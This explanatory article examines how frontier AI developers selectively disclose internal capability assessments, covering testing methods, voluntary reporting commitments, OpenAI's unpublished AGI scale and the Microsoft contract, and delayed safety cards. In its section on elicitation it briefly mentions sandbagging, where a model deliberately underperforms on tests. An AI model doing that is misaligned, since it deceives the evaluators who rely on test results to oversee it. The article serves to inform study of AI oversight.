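# Selective disclosure of internal capability assessments by frontier AI developers

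## What do AI developers test in private, and what have they promised to publish?

Frontier developers test their AI models in private and then decide which results to publish. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Their models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An internal capability assessment is any test, rating or scale that a developer uses privately to judge what its models can do, including what harm they could help someone cause. Selective disclosure means publishing some of these assessments, or sharing them with some audiences, while withholding others that would change what people conclude about the models.

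Outsiders can test a model themselves once it is on sale, but they depend largely on the developer's account of earlier versions and of models the company keeps for its own use. The term "selective disclosure" implies nothing about motive. A company may have sound reasons, such as security, for leaving a result out.

### From training run to system card

During a training run, computers adjust billions of a model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. The developer saves copies along the way, called checkpoints, and engineers test them while training continues, mostly with automated measures that take little computing power. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on testing practice from an industry body of large developers, gives perplexity as an example. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so a falling score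 on scientific papers suggests that the model is learning the science. Benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions or tasks, may not be informative until the developer has fine-tuned the model, or trained it further for particular kinds of work. A developer therefore has many scores for many checkpoints, and a published score may come from a different version than the one customers receive.

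Tests for dangerous capabilities are slower and cost more. They check whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether it is skilled at cyberattacks, and whether it can carry out AI research without people. The Frontier Model Forum describes a relatively cheap first step, comparing the new model with an older one already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it poses no greater biological risk. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can look for a bottleneck, meaning a skill whose absence stops most would-be attackers. For example, if experts think novices fail at hands-on laboratory work, the developer tests whether the model can get a novice through a laboratory protocol. The most demanding method simulates a large part of an attack. Novices attempt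 the core steps with and without the model, and the developer measures how much the model raises their success rate.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reserves the term "safety evaluation" for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from tests of its capabilities. A capability test might show that a model knows how to break into a server, while a safety evaluation would show whether it does so when a user asks. Both inform the decision to release a model. Anthropic also explains that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

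Every such score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability. They can write better prompts, supply tools, allow more attempts or train the model further for the task. The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the attempts are independent. A low score may understate a model's ability, because the model may have refused the question or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

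Safeguards also make test results harder to interpret. Pre-mitigation results, from a model tested before the developer adds protections such as refusals and filters, matter to anyone worried that someone could steal the model or bypass its safeguards. Post-mitigation results come from the protected version and are closer to what an ordinary user encounters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of the model as an agent performing computer tasks without the additional safeguards used in the company's products. For a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training.

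Staff use the test results to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which more safeguards or more reporting become necessary. Developers set out their thresholds in a safety framework, a written policy that links levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. Anthropic's framework has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model at CB-1 and below CB-2, and added that the company held this judgement "with some uncertainty". No single test is decisive, so staff weigh several results against the company's own written description of the threshold. The company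 can also change that description. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons among the changes to its framework.

By this stage, the developer's own staff may already be using the model for their work. Such use, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. Anthropic published the August report with redactions. The report includes notes on the coverage of unreleased models and describes the company's review before internal deployment. Its headings identify one model only as "Model 2".

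When developers release a model to the public, they normally publish a system card, also called a model card, which describes the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a card because they are the same model with different levels of protection. The general public gets Fable, and vetted users get Mythos, which blocks less in biology and cybersecurity. The card includes unfavorable findings as well as favorable ones. For example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low".

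A system card still presents only a selection of a developer's work. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic wrote that the model equalled or beat two earlier ones on "all cyber evaluations we report in this system card". This careful wording leaves open whether the company ran other cyber tests and how they came out.

### Withholding, delay and reframing

Selective disclosure takes three forms, which one hypothetical case can illustrate. A developer runs a trial in which novices work through a simulated weapons protocol. Those with its new model finish twice as often as those without it.

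- **Withholding** is never publishing the result. The developer releases the model with a long system card on coding, mathematics and cybersecurity, and the novice trial appears nowhere.
- **Delay** is publishing after the result was needed. The developer posts the full trial seven weeks after release, when hospitals have already signed contracts and a government consultation on the model has closed.
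- **Reframing** is publishing in terms that change what the result seems to show. The card appears on release day with the sentence "the model performs below expert level in weapons-related tasks". The sentence is true, and a reader would not guess from it that novices had doubled their success rate.

Delay is the easiest of these to establish from outside, because release and publication dates are public. In 2025, critics complained of such a delay with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Withholding is much harder to show. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven developers by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists more than ten reported chemical and biological evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and "None" for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An outsider cannot tell whether DeepSeek ran no such test or ran one and kept the result private.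 Only the second would be selective disclosure, because a developer that never tested has no finding to disclose, though it may be negligent about risk.

Poor reporting is also a separate problem, because a company can publish every result but explain its methods too thinly for anyone to interpret the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined what three comparatively detailed reports, on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, included and omitted about their methods. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. Such gaps can come from haste or from the lack of a common standard. They become selective disclosure when the developer knows that the missing detail would reverse the reader's conclusion. For example, a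 developer might report a low danger score without disclosing that testers allowed the model only one attempt and no tools.

Developers do not always gain by making their models look weaker, because the same ability can be both a selling point and a hazard. When companies agreed in 2023 to test for cyber capabilities, their written commitments noted that skill at finding software vulnerabilities also has defensive uses. Anthropic credits Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released", and those capabilities power Claude Security, a product for its business customers. The company also cites the increase in capability as its reason for a wider safety margin, under which its filters still block some harmless requests. In a single set of tests, Opus 5.5 showed both sides, helping with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate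 of the models Anthropic evaluated and refusing malicious requests at the lowest rate.

A developer that wants to impress investors or buyers, such as security firms, has reason to push a model for its best performance and publish the top score. One that fears new restrictions from regulators has reason to stop testing early or to stress what the model cannot do. Developers can therefore overstate or understate a model's capabilities, and one company could do both at once for different audiences.

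### The voluntary promises

Developers first made broad public promises about reporting in July 2023. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

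The full text of the companies' commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), opens with the principle that companies have a duty to test their systems for biological, cybersecurity and societal risks before release, including by "making the results of those assessments public". In item 6, the narrower operative promise, the companies undertake to report publicly on each significant new model that they release and that the commitments cover. Each report is to describe the company's safety tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

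The commitments apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as markers of that frontier. Item 6 covers public releases, so a developer doesn't have to report on a model it keeps inside the company. The item also sets no publication date and doesn't name anyone to decide what is "responsible" to disclose, so that decision is left to the developer. The invented company above could leave its novice trial out of the system card and still honour item 6 if it judged that publication would help attackers.

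Anthropic went further on one point, promising in *Model reporting and information sharing* to publish model cards with all future releases. It made this promise when Claude 2 was its newest model. The promise commits Anthropic to publishing a card with each release but leaves the contents largely open.

The second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and South Korean governments announced them on behalf of 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, and the UK government had added more signatories by February 2025. The text, reproduced in the document archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes well beyond the 2023 version on testing. The companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed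 to set thresholds for intolerable risk, monitor how close a model came to them, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France.

The Seoul text is more guarded about publication. Paragraph VII promises "public transparency on the implementation" of these steps, except where openness would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit for society. Item 6 had not mentioned commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold information. The companies should still share more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". A promise to be open about implementation is also weaker than a promise to publish results, because a developer could explain how it tests for weapons skills and who reviews the findings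 without publishing any scores. The signatories separately reaffirmed that they would publicly report capabilities and limitations, but did not specify which ones or when.

Both sets of commitments were voluntary and not legally binding, and neither provided for a penalty or an enforcement body. The White House described its list as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and statutory duties came later. The commitments still carry some weight, since rivals, journalists and governments can hold a company to what it signed. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for the Paris summit, reaffirms the promises from Seoul and from the earlier summit at Bletchley in England.

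Six companies signed a newer pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The findings go to that committee, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish them. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

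That same month, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the signatories, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Amodei explained that they matter because, although Anthropic's model cards and risk reports already run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026). In the commentary *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball takes this as a concession that a long report can still be incomplete, and argues that a company's account of its own incidents is incomplete even when nobody lies, because an employee decides where it ends.

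Amodei's admission is about who makes the selection. In the words Ball quotes, he did not say that Anthropic had left out any particular result or misled anyone. A month later, Anthropic stated in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

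## Why did OpenAI not publish its scale of AI capabilities?

In late 2024, OpenAI staff were preparing a paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which set out a scale of AI progress and placed the company's own models on it. OpenAI did not publish the paper. When developers cite commercial sensitivity as a reason for leaving something out, as Anthropic does, they usually mean that competitors could copy it. OpenAI had a more unusual commercial reason to be careful, because its contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, made some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most human work. People who spoke anonymously to the magazine WIRED linked the decision not to publish to negotiations with Microsoft, and OpenAI denied the link.

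### From staff meeting to draft paper

OpenAI's managers presented the scale to employees in July 2024, and the company shared it with the news agency Bloomberg. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed the levels:

- **Level 1:** chatbots that use natural language
- **Level 2:** "reasoners" that solve problems at a human level
- **Level 3:** agents that can take actions
- **Level 4:** innovators that can make new inventions
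- **Level 5:** systems that can do the work of an entire organisation

Managers told staff that OpenAI was close to Level 2, which they described as solving problems as well as a person with a PhD, without extra tools. They also reportedly showed a model based on GPT-4 with some new, more human-like reasoning abilities. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) compared OpenAI's scale to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, and noted that researchers at Google DeepMind had posted a different five-level scheme the year before.

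The July scale did not make clear at which level AGI begins. Fortune (2024) asked whether it might be Level 4, or whether a Level 6 was still to come. The Decoder matched Level 5 to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

The paper described the levels in more detail than their labels did. WIRED reported in June 2025 that it had seen a version dated September 2024. In that draft, a Level 1 system uses language fluently and does a wide range of tasks at least as well as a beginner. A Level 2 system does more advanced tasks on request, including some that would take a trained expert an hour. The draft put many of OpenAI's models at Level 1 and described some as approaching Level 2. Testers can check the one-hour criterion, at least roughly, by timing experts on a set of tasks and counting how many of the hour-long ones a model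 completes.

The project stopped at a late stage. According to WIRED, a copy editor had worked on the paper, and staff were planning a blog post to promote it.

The phrase "its secret AGI scale" therefore overstates how much OpenAI withheld. The press had reported the five labels in July, along with the managers' view that the company was nearing Level 2. OpenAI did not release the fuller definitions, the reasoning behind the placements, or a formal document that outsiders could quote as its own position.

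### How the AGI clause worked

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in July 2019, already set a limit at AGI. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The contract became public only years later, as an exhibit in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against the company. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to a news item reproduced in techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

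That definition leaves a lot to judgement, so it mattered who applied it. OpenAI gave the decision to the board of its nonprofit parent (Fortune, May 2024). Microsoft had no seat on that board. If the board declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier technology but lose access to the AGI system and what followed. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says this was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of new AI capabilities. The article adds that the board's power could also let OpenAI leave the contract or give it leverage to renegotiate.

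In 2023, the year Microsoft committed another $10 billion, it and OpenAI added a second test, called "sufficient AGI". *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'* (Maxwell, 2024) relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI would meet this test by developing a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. According to WIRED, Microsoft had to approve any claim that OpenAI had passed the test, while OpenAI's board could still declare AGI under the charter definition on its own.

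Accounts differ on how the two tests were related. Maxwell presents the profit figure as the companies' agreed definition of AGI, which would have made the board's judgement matter little. Court records support WIRED's version. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case, reports that until October 2025 a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models.

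OpenAI was far from meeting the profit test in any case. GeekWire reports that its revenue, before costs, was $2 billion in 2023 and more than $20 billion in 2025. California Insider's trial coverage describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that set a target return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, close to the $100 billion threshold. The target would rise with inflation and, from 2025, by a further 20% a year. A threshold of about that size would have kept Microsoft's rights in place until OpenAI could plausibly afford to pay that return. This is an inference from the two figures, and the negotiators may have chosen $100 billion for other reasons.

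Microsoft could block a claim that OpenAI had reached AGI under the profit test, but OpenAI's board could declare on its own that the company's systems were capable enough to qualify. Microsoft's main risk was therefore a declaration about capability, which was the subject of the unpublished paper.

### Who would have gained from publication?

Microsoft also had leverage. The 2019 agreement gave investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, and GeekWire reports that Microsoft's 85% share of the contributions effectively gave it a veto. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it would restructure that arm. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025. In June 2025, The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding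 approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. OpenAI had refused to remove it, according to an agency report published by TechCentral, *Microsoft wants AGI access* (2025). In a joint statement, the companies said that talks were ongoing and that they were optimistic.

A published scale could change how much Microsoft would give up in such a bargain. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing access to OpenAI's future models would cost Microsoft $50 billion, and that Microsoft sees a 20% chance that OpenAI's board will declare AGI and successfully defend the declaration in court. Microsoft should then be willing to give up as much as $10 billion to remove the clause. If a paper by OpenAI's own researchers cuts that chance to 5%, Microsoft should give up no more than $2.5 billion. A different paper could have raised the chance instead.

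Publishing the September draft would probably have made it harder for OpenAI to claim that it had achieved AGI. Having just placed most of its models at about a beginner's level, OpenAI would have struggled to persuade a court a few months later that it had built something better than humans at most paid work. Hardly anyone would have believed that claim in 2024 anyway, so the bigger effect would have come later, once models reached the middle of the scale. OpenAI's board might have wanted to declare AGI when a system could work for days as an agent or produce inventions. Anyone who equated AGI with Level 5, as The Decoder did, could have replied that the company was still a level or two short on its own scale.

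Publication could also have helped OpenAI. If the company had fixed its criteria in advance and a model later met them, a declaration of AGI would have looked less like a negotiating tactic and been harder for Microsoft to contest. But this would have worked only if the paper equated AGI with a particular level. WIRED reported that the draft deliberately avoided a single definition of AGI, on the grounds that the term was too vague and too binary.

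The clause, however, was binary. It needed a date for AGI's arrival, because Microsoft's rights covered only what came before it. On a graded scale, each generation of models can be somewhat more general than the last without any one of them being the first AGI. TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause*, a commentary on the dispute, makes the similar point that the framework challenges binary definitions. If OpenAI's researchers had argued publicly that AGI has no sharp boundary, Microsoft, which wanted the clause removed, could have quoted them to show that it was unworkable.

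On balance, silence suited OpenAI better than Microsoft. It left the board free to decide what counted as AGI, and the threat of declaring AGI depended on that freedom. Microsoft had some reason to worry about a public scale if OpenAI's models were likely to move up it quickly, but in late 2024 the paper's contents mostly favoured Microsoft's position. OpenAI may also have avoided publishing anything about a disputed term during the negotiation simply because it could not predict how Microsoft would use what it wrote.

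### Did the Microsoft talks stop the paper?

WIRED's anonymous sources said that people at OpenAI cited the Microsoft negotiations as an obstacle to publishing the paper. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had held the ideas back to protect the partnership, and described the five levels as an early attempt at terminology rather than a scientific research paper. Another anonymous source told WIRED that the paper had not met OpenAI's technical standards.

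The first group of sources is somewhat credible because a contract term existed that could have caused the concern they described. But people inside a company can accurately report what colleagues were saying without knowing the decision-maker's actual reason. Readers also cannot tell how close these sources were to the decision, or whether they all heard the explanation from the same person.

OpenAI has an interest in the denial, but a spokesperson made it on the record, and it would hurt the company if documents later contradicted it. The natural reading is that OpenAI was denying that the Microsoft deal was why it did not publish the paper. Read very literally, the denial leaves open the possibility that OpenAI held the paper back to keep its leverage over Microsoft rather than to protect the partnership, but press statements are rarely worded that carefully.

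The late stage of the project makes the explanation about technical standards look less plausible than it is. Copy editors do not check whether researchers could apply the levels consistently. The Level 1 definition is especially loose, because being a beginner means something very different in law than in carpentry. A company might reasonably not want its name on such a scale. It is still odd for this problem to surface only after someone had started planning the publicity.

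The two explanations could both be true. Reviewers might have found the paper weak, and managers who would otherwise have asked for another draft might have dropped it because the timing was awkward.

In July 2024, OpenAI shared its five levels with a major news agency even though the AGI clause was in force. This counts against the simplest version of the allegation, that the clause alone made the company keep the scale secret. If the contract mattered a few months later, it was because a formal paper with definitions would have been more useful to Microsoft than a list of labels, or because the negotiations had become more delicate.

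Some retellings have dropped these uncertainties. TBPN Digest's *WIRED's Kylie Robison on the OpenAI AGI paper suppression* (2025), a summary of an interview with WIRED's reporter, portrays OpenAI itself "citing Microsoft deal negotiations" as its reason for withholding the paper, which is the opposite of OpenAI's public position. TMCnet placed the paper at the centre of the talks between OpenAI and Microsoft, whereas WIRED described a debate inside OpenAI.

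OpenAI had a draft but did not publish it, and the contract gave the company a reason to hesitate. The claim that it withheld the draft for that reason remains an allegation, which OpenAI denies. Reviewers' comments on the draft, or a message cancelling publication, could settle the question. The Musk lawsuit has made many internal documents public, but GeekWire cautions that the exhibits it examined are a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his claims.

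### How the clause lost its force

Microsoft and OpenAI reached new terms on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI's restructuring closed. Under the terms OpenAI announced, it could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 with or without a verified declaration. Other terms, including Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, still depended on AGI. OpenAI's board could no longer cut Microsoft off on its own, and Microsoft had much less to lose from a declaration.

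A public scale could still have mattered under these terms, perhaps more than before in one respect. A panel needs criteria, and either company could have proposed the levels written by OpenAI's own staff.

The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the two companies said in a joint statement that nothing in the announcements changed their October terms. Willison (2026), who has traced the clause's wording over the years, quotes their confirmation that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same.

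Two months later the companies amended the deal again. According to a post dated 27 April (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The post does not mention AGI, but Willison took that phrase to mean the end of the AGI clause, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) likewise concluded that the AGI condition on the payments had gone. Under the October terms, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods was to end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI did not explain in April what had happened to that provision.

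OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, soon spoke about AGI much more freely. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from the news site The New Stack.

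The sequence fits the theory that the contract had made OpenAI careful about what it published on AGI, but it fits equally well with Astra being far more capable than anything the company had in 2024. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the launch, counts 129 days between the April amendment and Brockman's remarks, and concedes that the dates establish "a sequence, not a motive". It also notes that OpenAI's launch materials did not show how Astra met the charter's definition. They left out results from GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, which is closer to the definition than the mathematics and puzzle scores the company did publish. The omission does not show whether OpenAI had run GDPval on Astra. Even a high score would not have proved that Astra met the definition, because GDPval tests single tasks rather than whole jobs.

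The Microsoft contract may explain what happened in 2024, but it does not explain any silence since April 2026 well, because a declaration of AGI no longer ends OpenAI's payments or Microsoft's licence. A different contract, with Amazon, may have created a new incentive. Amazon made a large contribution to OpenAI's $110 billion fundraising in early 2026. Part of that money could depend on OpenAI either listing its shares or achieving AGI, according to a report by The Information cited in The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. If that condition exists and is still in force, OpenAI would gain money by reaching AGI, and a demanding public scale could delay the payment. Brockman's remark does not rule this out, because The New Stack took it to refer to the Microsoft agreement.

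## Which test results were withheld or published late?

OpenAI's unpublished Five Levels paper set out a scale for rating models, but most public disputes over disclosure have been about test results. These disputes tend to start when a company releases a model without the usual system card. A missing card alone doesn't prove that the company has results to withhold. In some of the cases below, the company confirmed that it had results on release day. In others, the evidence is an adviser's word, an anonymous employee's account, or an inference.

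| Model | Release | Safety document | Days between | Missing at release | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | July 2024 | With the release, in a research paper | 0 | Scores from a weapons-planning trial; any test without safeguards | Meta reported only its conclusion, that the model gave no significant help |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | Early February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 22 | The whole card | OpenAI did more testing before a wider release |
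| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 (short card); 28 April (detailed results) | 22; 34 | The whole card, then the dangerous-capability results | The release was "experimental", later a "preview" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None planned | – | The whole card | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | The whole card | xAI did not answer Fortune's questions |

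### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. It called the model "experimental" and said it beat rival models on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Within days, according to TIME, Google had opened the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users, explaining on X that it wanted to get the model to more people "asap".

Google's explanation changed over the next three weeks. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. Doshi said that at the production launch Google would publish a model card with the results of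 tests it had already run. The card came out on 16 April, by which time Google was calling the model a "preview". It was six pages long, and Google promised a fuller technical report "once per model family" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google published detailed results in a 17-page update on 28 April and a longer report in late June.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested that the delay might mean Google had released the model before it finished testing, or that it had finished but adopted a policy of withholding results until every user had access.

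Both readings could be partly right. Google said in its April statement that it had completed development evaluations and assurance evaluations before release. It runs the first while training a model and uses the second to check behaviour such as whether the model breaks Google's content rules. It tests for dangerous capabilities separately, under its safety framework. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, summarises those results but gives no test dates. The card also explains that Google runs these tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, and that its results for the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a dangerous level. By that reasoning, Google could have released 2.5 before finishing the dangerous-capability tests on it. So by its own account, Google had some safety results on 25 March and did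 not publish them for 22 days, but it is unknown whether it already had the more important dangerous-capability results.

One of the later results would have interested outsiders, because it showed that the version released on 25 March had reached Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google sets its alert thresholds well below its "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards. On one set of hacking tasks, the model solved 11 of the 28 rated medium and 4 of the 12 rated hard. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but that future models might. It wrote that it was "putting in place a response plan" of more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. The wording is weak evidence that Google got the result after release. A plan still in preparation would be a slow response to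 a result from before 25 March, but a large company can easily take six weeks to write one.

The same card shows that Google left out the outside testers' results. The company wrote that both its own staff and outside testers had evaluated the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but that it was reporting "solely on internal evaluations". When testing for chemical weapons risks, Google's staff did not ask the model open-ended chemistry questions for experts to assess, and Google said the outside testers had covered chemistry. The May card therefore gave readers no expert assessment of how the model answered such questions.

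The card did not name the outside testers either. In April, Nolan and Kahn asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google's statement did not address the question. In August, Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and three other groups, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It said the institute received the model only after the release on 25 March.

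TIME published that answer on 29 August 2025, alongside news of an open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. The signatories, who included the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. They asked the company to:

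- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model
- publish safety reports on a set timeline for every future release
- name the government agencies and other outside parties that test each model, and say exactly when they do so

Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". The statement was accurate, but readers who hadn't seen TIME's article would probably have assumed that UK AISI tested the model before its public release.

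Neither the Seoul commitments, which Google had signed, nor the White House ones set a deadline for publishing results, so it is hard to call a report that came 22 days late a breach of them. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* partly accepts this, accusing Google of violating only "the spirit" of the commitment to assess risks before deployment. Its stronger charge concerns another paragraph of the Seoul text, in which companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in their risk assessments. Reporters asked Google about this directly in April, and the company did not answer until August. That paragraph has no deadline either, but such a long delay in answering a direct question is hard to reconcile with it.

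### Research papers at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal vetting of research papers. Current and former staff said that the company now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before publication, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current employee said that DeepMind had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, particularly OpenAI's GPT-4.

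If that account is right, DeepMind had an unfavourable comparison and withheld it. But the claim rests on one anonymous employee, so it is less well supported than the claim that DeepMind tightened its vetting. The same employee said that DeepMind had also stopped a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it feared the paper would look like retaliation, so the vetting did not always favour Gemini. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. The company said that it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish.

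### Deep Research, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to subscribers of ChatGPT's $200-a-month Pro plan in early February 2025. The safety report came 22 days later, by TIME's count. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) confirms that test results existed before the release, stating that the company had already completed "rigorous safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews". Preparedness evaluations are OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities.

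OpenAI rated Deep Research "medium" for weapons, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy, the four risks it then tracked. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules then allowed it to release a model. Paying customers had used the tool for three weeks before outsiders could learn of these ratings.

OpenAI said it used the time before deep research's wider release for more human and automated testing. Willison's *Deep research System Card* (2025) records that the card appeared on the day OpenAI began rolling the tool out to its $20-a-month subscribers. An online petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, had complained that OpenAI would commit to publishing the card only at that point. The petition is weak evidence of what OpenAI said, though the dates fit. Google reasoned similarly about Gemini. Both companies treated an early release to many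 people as not yet requiring a report, which is why the UK lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 with no plan to publish a system card. A spokesperson explained that it was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report that AllSides (2025) excerpted. OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, beat it on many benchmarks. But the White House commitments compared models with the 2023 frontier, and GPT-4.1 was almost certainly more powerful than that. OpenAI also advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation it had published. Kahn and Nolan note that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the improvement had pushed GPT-4.1 past one of the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI may have tested for this and withheld the results, or it may have relied on its tests of stronger models, which would be a reasonable shortcut and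 which no public evidence rules out.

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Grok 4*). It announced strong benchmark scores but published no model card. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, though not the White House ones. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that it had skipped safety testing and wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals", without giving results. The company did not answer questions about whether a card existed (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

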